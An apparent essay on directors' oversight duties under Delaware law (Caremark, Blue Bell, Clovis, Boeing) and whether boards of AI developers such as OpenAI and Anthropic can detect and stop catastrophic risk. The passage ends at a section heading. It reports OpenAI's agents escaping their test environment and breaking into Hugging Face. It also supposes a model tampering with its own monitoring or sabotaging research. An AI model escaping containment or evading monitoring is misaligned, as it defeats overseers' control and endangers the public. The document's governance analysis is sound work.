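Caremark International, a health care company, paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about directors' duties, approved a modest settlement because he thought the claim was weak. But he explained when such a claim could succeed, and the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Shareholders in that case sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders couldn't point to warnings that the directors had ignored.

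Directors can breach the duty by failing completely to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring what it reports. Zurn (2021) explains in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that in either case directors are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their job, which courts treat as bad faith, and not if they were merely careless. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

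Delaware law lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith.

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company rather than the people its product injured. They usually have to convince the judge that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue, because a majority of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability. At this stage, the judge assumes the shareholders' detailed allegations are true. None of the rulings discussed here followed a trial, so the facts are mostly allegations, although the shareholders drew many from board minutes and other company records.

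### Listeria at Blue Bell

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American manufacturers, caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut down production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its staff, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's summary of the case, also titled *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The shareholder who sued found no mention of them in that year's board minutes.

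The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in 2018, but the Supreme Court revived it on June 18, 2019. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) reports that one fact that counted against the directors was the board's lack of a food safety committee. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court also reasoned that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations didn't imply that the board itself had a system for monitoring food safety.

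Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general "operational issues", but they chose whether those reports covered food safety. According to JD Supra, the court would not accept this for a matter that was "essential and mission critical". Directors cannot reliably learn about the company's most important risk if managers decide whether to tell them.

### Clovis and its one promising drug

Clovis Oncology had no products on the market, and its prospects depended largely on one of the three drugs it was developing, a lung cancer treatment called Roci. *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Slights, 2019) describes a board of experienced scientists and investors who spent hours discussing Roci's clinical trial. The board clearly had a reporting system, so the main question was whether the directors had ignored its warnings.

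The trial measured the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank. Under the protocol Clovis had chosen, a patient counted only if a second scan confirmed the shrinkage. Clovis included unconfirmed cases and told investors that Roci worked in about 60% of patients, which made the drug look competitive with a rival from AstraZeneca.

From June 2014, the directors saw signs that this figure was wrong. Managers told them that it would improve as patients got second and third scans, and one slide labelled the figure "Unconfirmed". In December 2014, the directors read that the rate would fall below 60%, and possibly below 50%. In July 2015, a week after managers received a final figure of 42%, all the directors signed a prospectus that still gave 60%, and Clovis raised more than $316 million from investors.

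The board also learned that Roci was causing a serious heart side effect more often than the company had disclosed. In November 2015, after questions from the FDA, Clovis announced that the confirmed response rate was as low as 28% to 34%. Its shares immediately fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion in market value. Clovis abandoned the drug in May 2016.

On October 1, 2019, Slights let the oversight claim go ahead. He described Roci as Clovis's "mission critical product" and held that the directors should have paid especially close attention to compliance with the rules governing its trial. He also acknowledged that the shareholders might struggle to show that the board had caused the loss, because the drug may not have worked. By then, Clovis had settled a separate investor lawsuit for $142 million in cash and shares and agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission a $20 million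 penalty.

The directors' expertise counted against them because it was reasonable to infer that they understood the warnings. A board can't protect itself just by receiving more reports.

### Boeing before and between the crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be tilting up too far. MCAS relied on one sensor, and more than 216 incident reports to the FAA had involved that type of sensor. On October 29, 2018, MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing all 157.

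Boeing had both product-level and enterprise-wide oversight. Its Safety Review Board, run by mid-level managers such as the chief pilot and senior engineers, dealt with concerns about aircraft safety. The directors' audit committee oversaw Enterprise Risk Visibility, an annual process that collected the main risks from every business unit. But Zurn recounts that the Safety Review Board had no link to the directors, and that the company-wide process concentrated on production and finance. None of the directors' five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, none of them asked whether its larger engines would affect safety, according to three people at the meeting.

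After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal crash every two to three years if Boeing didn't correct the software. Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, took a week to contact the directors about the crash, then told them that the fleet was safe. They first discussed the crash together on an optional call on November 23. At their December meeting, they set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. On February 25, thirteen days before the second crash, they decided to put off any investigation, probably until the regulators had finished theirs.

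Boeing's directors could have behaved differently. Five days after the second crash, one of them, Arthur Collins, proposed devoting an entire meeting to quality. He recalled that at Medtronic, a medical device company, he had begun every board meeting with product safety. In April 2019, the directors spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and critically examined MCAS for the first time. They created a permanent safety committee in August.

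On September 7, 2021, Zurn allowed the shareholders to pursue the directors for both kinds of breach. The directors had set up no system for overseeing aircraft safety, and they had then ignored the warning of the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unable to sue the officers itself. The case settled for $237.5 million. JD Supra calls that sum "staggering", though it was only a little over 1% of the $20 billion, excluding legal costs, that Boeing estimated the crashes had cost it.

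### What "mission critical" requires

The three rulings require the board itself to monitor the risk at the centre of the company's business. Directors can't leave this to managers, and a general risk process doesn't meet the requirement if it omits that risk. They still have wide freedom in designing the system. They can use a committee or the full board and decide how often to ask for reports, as long as information about the central risk routinely reaches them.

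This also applies to companies with more than one product. Boeing had four divisions, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of its revenue in 2017. It had a product safety group and a company-wide risk process, but it got into trouble because nothing carried safety information from one to the other. I find this the most useful of the three cases for AI developers because it suggests that a company with a good release review and a good risk register can still miss a catastrophe if its directors see only the register.

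In a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. A developer's head of safety who hid a serious warning from the board could therefore be in more legal danger than the directors.

### Suits that failed

In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of Citigroup, a bank that had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. The shareholders said the directors had ignored many warnings about the housing market. Chancellor William Chandler replied that the directors had made a business judgment that went badly. In a passage that Slights quotes, he wrote that directors must decide with "imperfect information, limited resources, and uncertain future", and that personal liability for wrong decisions would stop them from taking useful risks.

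Later cases keep this distinction between business risk and breaking the law. In Clovis, the court repeated it and noted that claims are more likely to succeed when a board fails to monitor compliance with legal rules. Lipton and colleagues list a 2011 decision in favour of Goldman Sachs's directors among the dismissed suits. Under the Citigroup ruling, the law is fairly lenient towards directors who let one unit of a bank threaten the whole company, unless that unit also broke the law.

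Russian hackers hid malicious code in a SolarWinds software update that as many as 18,000 customers installed. Shareholders sued, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. In 2022, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the suit. Two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and he held that their poor reporting to the board was not bad faith. He also gave weight to the fact that SolarWinds hadn't broken a specific cybersecurity law and that outside criminals had done the damage.

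Boeing's directors won the next case against them. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX over Portland, Oregon, injuring several people. Workers had removed its bolts during a repair and never put them back. Boeing's board was by then receiving extensive safety reports, and the shareholders who sued cited dozens of warnings in them about suppliers, inexperienced workers and weak quality control. On August 13, 2026, Justice Zurn, who had returned to the Court of Chancery for this case, dismissed the suit. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, she saw the reports as evidence that the directors were doing their duty, and noted that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

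The same judge reached opposite results about the same company largely because its board had changed between the two cases. Settlements with shareholders contributed to those changes, as did agreements with the Justice Department and the FAA, so oversight suits can improve a board. But an airliner still took off with bolts missing. The law requires only that directors make an honest attempt at oversight, so a board can meet that standard and still fail to prevent an accident.

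### Would the duty cover an AI catastrophe?

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A month later, lawyers quoted in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* expected the earlier cases to serve as a blueprint. Applying those cases to AI developers therefore means reasoning by analogy.

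OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Clovis because nearly all their income depends on one family of models. Both also say publicly that their models could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is about preventing thousands of deaths, and Anthropic's share prospectus warns investors about catastrophic incidents. A director of either company could hardly argue that catastrophic risk was a side issue. It is harder to argue that this risk is mission critical at Google, which earns most of its money from advertising. A judge might decide that any danger capable of destroying the company is mission critical, but in the Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing cases the risk came from the product the company most relied on for income.

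Loss of control probably fits the precedents better than misuse does. If a developer's own agents do the damage, the developer is in much the same position as Boeing, whose software pushed the aircraft down. If a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the directors can cite SolarWinds and blame a criminal. That defence would be weaker if they knew the safeguards against such misuse weren't working.

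Directors of a frontier developer would need regular reports on its models' dangerous abilities and on any failure to contain them, and managers shouldn't be able to leave out bad news. General advice to boards doesn't go this far. *AI Safety*, by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, recommends that boards understand how their companies use AI and review the governance framework periodically, which is sensible for a retailer with a chatbot.

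OpenAI's board has also had a warning comparable to the Lion Air crash. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment (California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The allegation is about the company, and the directors may not have known of those signs, but they know about the attack now. If similar agents caused a much worse incident, a court would examine what the board had done since July. The directors would be liable only if they had consciously ignored the warning, so OpenAI's pauses in training and its wider monitoring would help them.

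### Lawful but dangerous decisions

Suppose a developer's directors receive an accurate report that its internal agents have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. They question the risk officer, decide that the benefits justify the risk and record their reasons. If the company isn't breaking the law, the directors are probably safe from an oversight claim, because they had a reporting system and paid attention to it, and under the Citigroup ruling their decision looks like a judgment about business risk. The oversight duty mainly exposes directors to liability when they never ask about a danger, so it does little to restrain those who understand the odds and accept them on everyone else's behalf.

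New AI laws reduce the number of decisions that are dangerous but lawful. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so breaking a promise in that framework can now violate the law. If directors learned that staff had skipped a promised assessment and did nothing, their case would look a lot like Clovis, where the company had also chosen the protocol it failed to follow. But the requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer whose framework never commits it to stop at a particular level of risk doesn't break the framework by continuing past that level.

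Older laws may also apply. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which mentions AI (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, November 16, 2026). A few days earlier, four nonprofits brought an unfair competition claim against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over escapes and attacks by their models (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If the courts accept these theories, failing to contain an agent could be unlawful even where no AI statute forbids it, and directors could no longer treat containment purely as a business risk.

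### Suits against directors so far

Both of those cases are against companies. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a suit accusing a frontier developer's directors of failing to oversee catastrophic risk. Shareholders have sued directors over AI, but for other reasons.

The closest case is *Rosen v. Pichai*, which a shareholder of Google's parent company, Alphabet, filed in a federal court in California on November 11, 2026. *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the shareholder accuses thirteen directors and officers of adopting an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints. He blames the strategy for a "tidal wave of litigation" (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). He also alleges that investors were unaware of these risks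 while Alphabet was buying back $169.6 billion of its shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*). The precedents favour this kind of claim because it alleges that the company broke existing law and that the board had warnings.

Other suits are further from safety:

- Apple's directors face a similar claim about copyrighted training material, as Konnath (2026), in *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, reports.
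- An Oracle investor accuses its board of concealing the financial risks of building data centres, according to Corso (2026), in *Ellison, Oracle Board Accused Of Hiding AI Buildout Risks*.
- Tesla shareholders say that its board let Elon Musk move staff and chips to his own AI company, xAI (Quartz's *Tesla shareholders just sued Elon Musk for 'brazen disloyalty'*).

Elon Musk asked a court to remove Sam Altman from the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk seeks removal of OpenAI's Altman, Brockman in lawsuit* (2026) reports. He alleged that OpenAI had misled him into donating $38 million by promising to remain a nonprofit. In May 2026, a jury deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Sega's *Мъск загуби делото срещу OpenAI*.

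### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main operating company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money to protect the public, but they generally need to connect the spending to the shareholders' long-term interests. Delaware's statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter.

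This matters for the hypothetical developer whose shareholders, protected by limited liability, would be better off if it refused a $2 billion precaution against catastrophe. If the developer is a public benefit corporation, its directors can openly approve the precaution to protect the public. Directors of an ordinary company might also approve it, but they would have to argue that it protected the company's reputation or its relations with regulators.

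The statute doesn't require directors to approve the precaution, however. They satisfy the balancing requirement if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The statute gives members of the public no right to sue directors, even if the company's conduct puts the public in danger. The ordinary oversight duty still applies, and public benefit status may strengthen it slightly. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors would find it especially awkward to argue that safety wasn't mission critical.

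OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule. When Delaware's attorney general allowed the company to restructure in October 2025, OpenAI agreed that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This rules out profit, the most obvious reason to take a risk. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely claim that releasing a risky model served that mission.

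Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the company, which is a $30 billion stake if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's planned share sale would therefore make it much easier for investors to challenge its directors for neglecting the public.

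## Can the board of an AI developer see the danger and stop it?

Delaware's courts judge directors only on whether they made an honest attempt at oversight. To prevent a disaster, directors also need to learn of the danger in time, have the authority to stop the company, and keep their seats long enough to prevent their decision from being reversed. OpenAI's directors had that authority in November 2023, but they thought the chief executive was withholding information from them, and most of them lost their seats soon after they dismissed him.

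### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. On November 17, the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

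After OpenAI's board removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Altman was back after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*).

An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The case doesn't show whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because the directors weren't trying to stop one. They also gave employees very little evidence. A board with test results showing that a model had tampered with its own monitoring might get more support from staff, many of whom would understand the tests.

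The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right was of little use once the people who would have to run the company without him threatened to leave.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake. It can appoint and remove all of the company's directors, which is roughly the same power that proved so hard to use in 2023.

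A narrower power, to halt a model's release, may be more useful. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, OpenAI agreed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could order changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that met the company's safety thresholds. Altman or someone he designates still makes the ordinary release decision, so the committee matters most when it disagrees with that decision. Holding back one model may cost the company months of sales, but it leaves its leaders in place, so employees have much less reason to revolt. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 caused no public upheaval comparable to the one in 2023.

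The public accounts of that cancellation don't show whether the committee took part, so it isn't evidence that the committee works. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such companies are governed when they have to publish so little. It is also unclear how far the committee's power extends to unreleased models. Halting a model's release would not help if the danger came from employees' use of it inside the company. The committee would then have to rely on its broader power over safety procedures.

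Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They may have to approve a sales plan in one role and block the product it depends on in the other. Aprill thinks it is hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's stake in OpenAI adds to the conflict, because a delay that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the foundation's assets.

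OpenAI has reduced the overlap on the committee. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, as a director and committee member. He also attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. This partly addresses the 2023 complaint, because he can compare what managers tell the company's directors with what they tell the committee.

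*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, figures Christiano describes as subjective beliefs. He thinks that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His appointment gives the committee someone who understands the technical evidence and has publicly said that developers should slow down when necessary. But he is one member, and his presence on the committee doesn't meet his own standard, which is that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

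The committee's power is more secure than a promise in OpenAI's own safety framework, because OpenAI would need to go back to the state attorneys general to change the agreement. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it in case its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share sale in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans.

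### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. According to WXXI News' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately. Its new shareholders have very little say over who runs the company.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own a separate company, Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares.

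The prospectus warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' control far exceeds their financial stake. Together they hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly 10% of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

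The founders don't choose most of the directors, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share, which lets it appoint and remove four of the seven. The founders normally choose the other three through their own share. When Anthropic described the trust, it explained that it had decided early on that public benefit status wasn't enough, because that status lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public.

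The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, an advantage over a foundation that owns a quarter of the company it oversees. They elect their own successors. In late October 2026, one of the five places was empty, and the other four belonged to:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
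- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees are accomplished, but none is known for AI safety research. In his close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees could make up for this by appointing directors who know the subject or by asking outside experts to review Anthropic's reports.

The trustees' independence also depends on the people involved. The founders helped select the first trustees. In August 2026, the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no suggestion that he did anything improper. But if trustees can expect executive jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good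 terms with its managers.

### A majority of seats, but not of directors

The trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It also has no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them with people who agreed.

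In practice, the trust hasn't always had a majority on the board. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined on April 14, 2026, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now outnumbered the rest. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned the following month, which left the board split three to three. His seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

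Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. If the three trust-appointed directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three hadn't, Amodei could have decided the matter. He couldn't have broken a tie where he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably have included a vote on his own dismissal. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the empty seat. It didn't do so for more than four months, which suggests that the trustees didn't see an urgent need for a majority.

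Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board, and KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. She also chairs the board. The trust's power was supposed to make directors more independent of management, but the resulting exemption has allowed a manager to help choose them.

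### How the founders could undo the trust

Suppose the trust fills all four of its seats, and those directors vote to withhold a model that the founders want to release. The founders can't outvote them on the board, and their 50.1% share doesn't let them remove directors appointed by the trust.

They could then try to dissolve the trust, which requires the consent of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders' votes, according to WXXI News. In thezvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if they act with employees, who have their own class of shares for voting on certain matters. Roberto Tallarita, who had doubted since 2023 that corporate governance could restrain AI companies, told WXXI News that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over a safety decision.

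This would resemble what happened at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic's founders and employees would have a formal procedure to follow. Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. Tallarita expects a safety decision that hurts profits to lower the share price and lead investors to pressure the company. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares should weaken their financial motive, though they might still want more to give.

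Requiring unanimity protects the trust well when the founders disagree, because any one of them could save it by refusing to go along. It offers much less protection in the more likely case that founders who have worked together for years agree that the trustees are being too cautious.

Before the listing, the threat to the trust came from shareholders. The trust's designers let a supermajority of them override the trustees, and required a larger supermajority as time passed and the technology became more powerful, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under the new rules, outside investors can't dissolve the trust without the founders. That makes the trust safer from investors who want quick profits, but it gives the final say to the founders, most of whom are managers or senior staff the directors are supposed to oversee.

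The founders' special share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Anthropic's board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so anyone trying to take over the board would normally have to win more than one election.

### What Anthropic's directors learn, and when

Narasimhan and Chris Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience with products that must pass a safety review before they go on sale. But neither man trained as an AI researcher, so the committee has to rely on others to tell it whether a test for deception is any good. OpenAI's safety committee has an advantage here because it includes two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

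Much of what Anthropic's directors know about catastrophic risk comes from the company's Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company should do about developing or deploying its models. They don't have to send the report to the board and the trust until they have approved it, when they must also include their decisions and the internal criticism.

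The internal criticism lets directors find out whether the company's own experts disagreed with its conclusions. Boeing's directors had no such channel before the 737 MAX crashes. Anthropic's directors also receive quarterly updates on employees' reports that the company may have broken its policy. If an investigation confirms a report and finds a material safety risk, managers must tell the board promptly. An employee with a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can take it to at least one director.

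Anthropic's directors normally learn about a Risk Report after managers have acted on it. The exception is a report that relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous too. In that case, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

Suppose tests suggest that a new model might sabotage research. If managers conclude that their safeguards keep the risk low, they can approve the report themselves. If they conclude that the risk is high but that a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, they need the approval of the board and the trust. The rule sensibly gives directors a vote when competition is most likely to distort the company's judgment. But it also gives managers a reason to call the risk low, because they can then make the decision themselves.

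Other people could notice if managers did this. At least 200 employees receive the complete report, and the trust can order an outside review and must approve the reviewers. A simpler rule, suggested by analysts at GovAI, would require the board's approval for any model above a fixed level of ability. Managers would still have to decide whether a model had reached that level, but they couldn't avoid a vote by choosing a different argument.

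The prospectus apparently doesn't require managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to do so. Anthropic's directors, like those of an ordinary Delaware company, can overrule managers without such a requirement, but they would need to find out about the release early enough and choose to intervene.

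### Has Anthropic's board ever said no?

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 9, the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained available only to selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told WXXI News that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped the company delay, but that they believed they were "leading the pack" at the time.

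The developer did delay the model, and it gave something up by doing so. But when trustees and founders agree, a delay doesn't show whether one group could restrain the other. Holding back a model is also easier when no competitor has anything similar to sell.

Amodei's own list of costly decisions includes the Mythos delay, very strict filters on biology questions and a dispute with the Defense Department. The dispute arose because Anthropic resisted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. Thezvi accepts that the listed decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

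The pause on releases that Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had been publicly listed for only eleven days, and not all of its rivals had agreed to pause. The decision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept some commercial cost for safety.

The directors are not known to have overruled the chief executive in any of these decisions. The decisions are therefore better evidence of the founders' intentions than of the board's ability to restrain them. If Amodei and his colleagues changed their minds, or if someone less cautious replaced them, the company's past restraint would be weak evidence of what its directors could do.

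### Who controls the other developers

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) develop frontier models and run other large businesses. Their boards differ in who can replace the directors.

| Company | Who has most control over the choice of directors | Separate from the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Partly, since many directors sit on both boards |
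| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders for three | The trust is; the chief executive is one of the founders |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, its founders | Yes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | Yes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | No |

Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If a director at either company wanted to stop a model and the chief executive didn't, the chief executive would have the most power over whether that director kept the seat. Anthropic's founders have similar voting power, but they have to agree among themselves, and they can't directly remove the trust's four directors.

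The board committees that oversee AI at large technology companies usually cover many other subjects. As of 2024, Microsoft's board oversaw responsible AI through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which also dealt with privacy and competition. That year, an investor in Alphabet proposed adding AI oversight to the charter of the board's Audit and Compliance Committee. The board opposed the change, and shareholders voted it down.

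A committee can oversee a catastrophic risk that its charter doesn't mention. But "responsible AI" can mean anything from biased hiring software to a model that escapes human control. A committee with a broad charter could spend its whole meeting on hiring software, much as Boeing's company-wide risk process neglected aircraft safety. Naming catastrophic AI risk in the charter would at least make it harder for managers to leave the subject off the agenda.

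### Does a diversified company pay less attention?

Directors with more businesses to oversee plausibly spend less time on each. Alphabet's directors have to deal with advertising, competition cases and cloud computing, as well as what a future Gemini model might do. The law may reinforce this, since courts have applied the oversight duty most strictly to the product a company depends on.

A diversified company also depends less on revenue from its models. If Anthropic withheld its models for a year, it would have little else to sell, whereas Alphabet would still have its advertising business and Microsoft its office software. Directors at Alphabet and Microsoft might therefore find it easier to vote for a delay, although Google also needs good models to keep people using its search engine.

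SaferAI's scores for risk governance offer a rough test of the claim that diversified companies are less attentive. The four companies that specialise in AI averaged about 25%, and the eight with other businesses, or a parent that has them, averaged about 21%. The difference comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored well above Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The other two specialists, Magic and Cohere, had the two lowest scores of the twelve. Anthropic and OpenAI both presented safety as central to their purpose from the beginning.

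The scores for board oversight alone also weaken the claim, since Naver, best known for its search engine, scored the same as OpenAI. The companies' written commitments suggest that a company with other businesses can still set up proper oversight, though they don't show how many hours any board spends on catastrophic risk.

Google and Meta also cooperated with outside testers, taking part in METR's assessment in early 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Managers may have made that decision without their boards, but having other products to sell evidently didn't make the two companies indifferent to the risks.

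Diversified companies can also be exposed to catastrophic risk through developers they don't control. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, but Lichtenberg reports that these shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Both companies have commercial leverage, since Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's. A director of Alphabet who worried about one of Anthropic's models could ask Google to raise the matter as a supplier, but Google would risk losing one of its largest customers.

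Meta's record on child safety suggests that a controlling founder can be a bigger obstacle than a crowded agenda. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, but Meta resisted them, and other shareholders couldn't outvote Zuckerberg. The activists' warnings concerned Meta's main business, which its directors had good reason to watch closely. In August 2026, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

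## Can catastrophic risk be measured and limited across a whole company?

A board could cap its company's chance of causing a catastrophe only if someone estimated the risk from each model and activity and added up the estimates. Nuclear engineers similarly add up the risks from the different ways a reactor can fail. Researchers have described how an AI developer might do this, but critics doubt that anyone can estimate the individual risks well enough for the total to be useful.

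### Turning a risk tolerance into something engineers can measure

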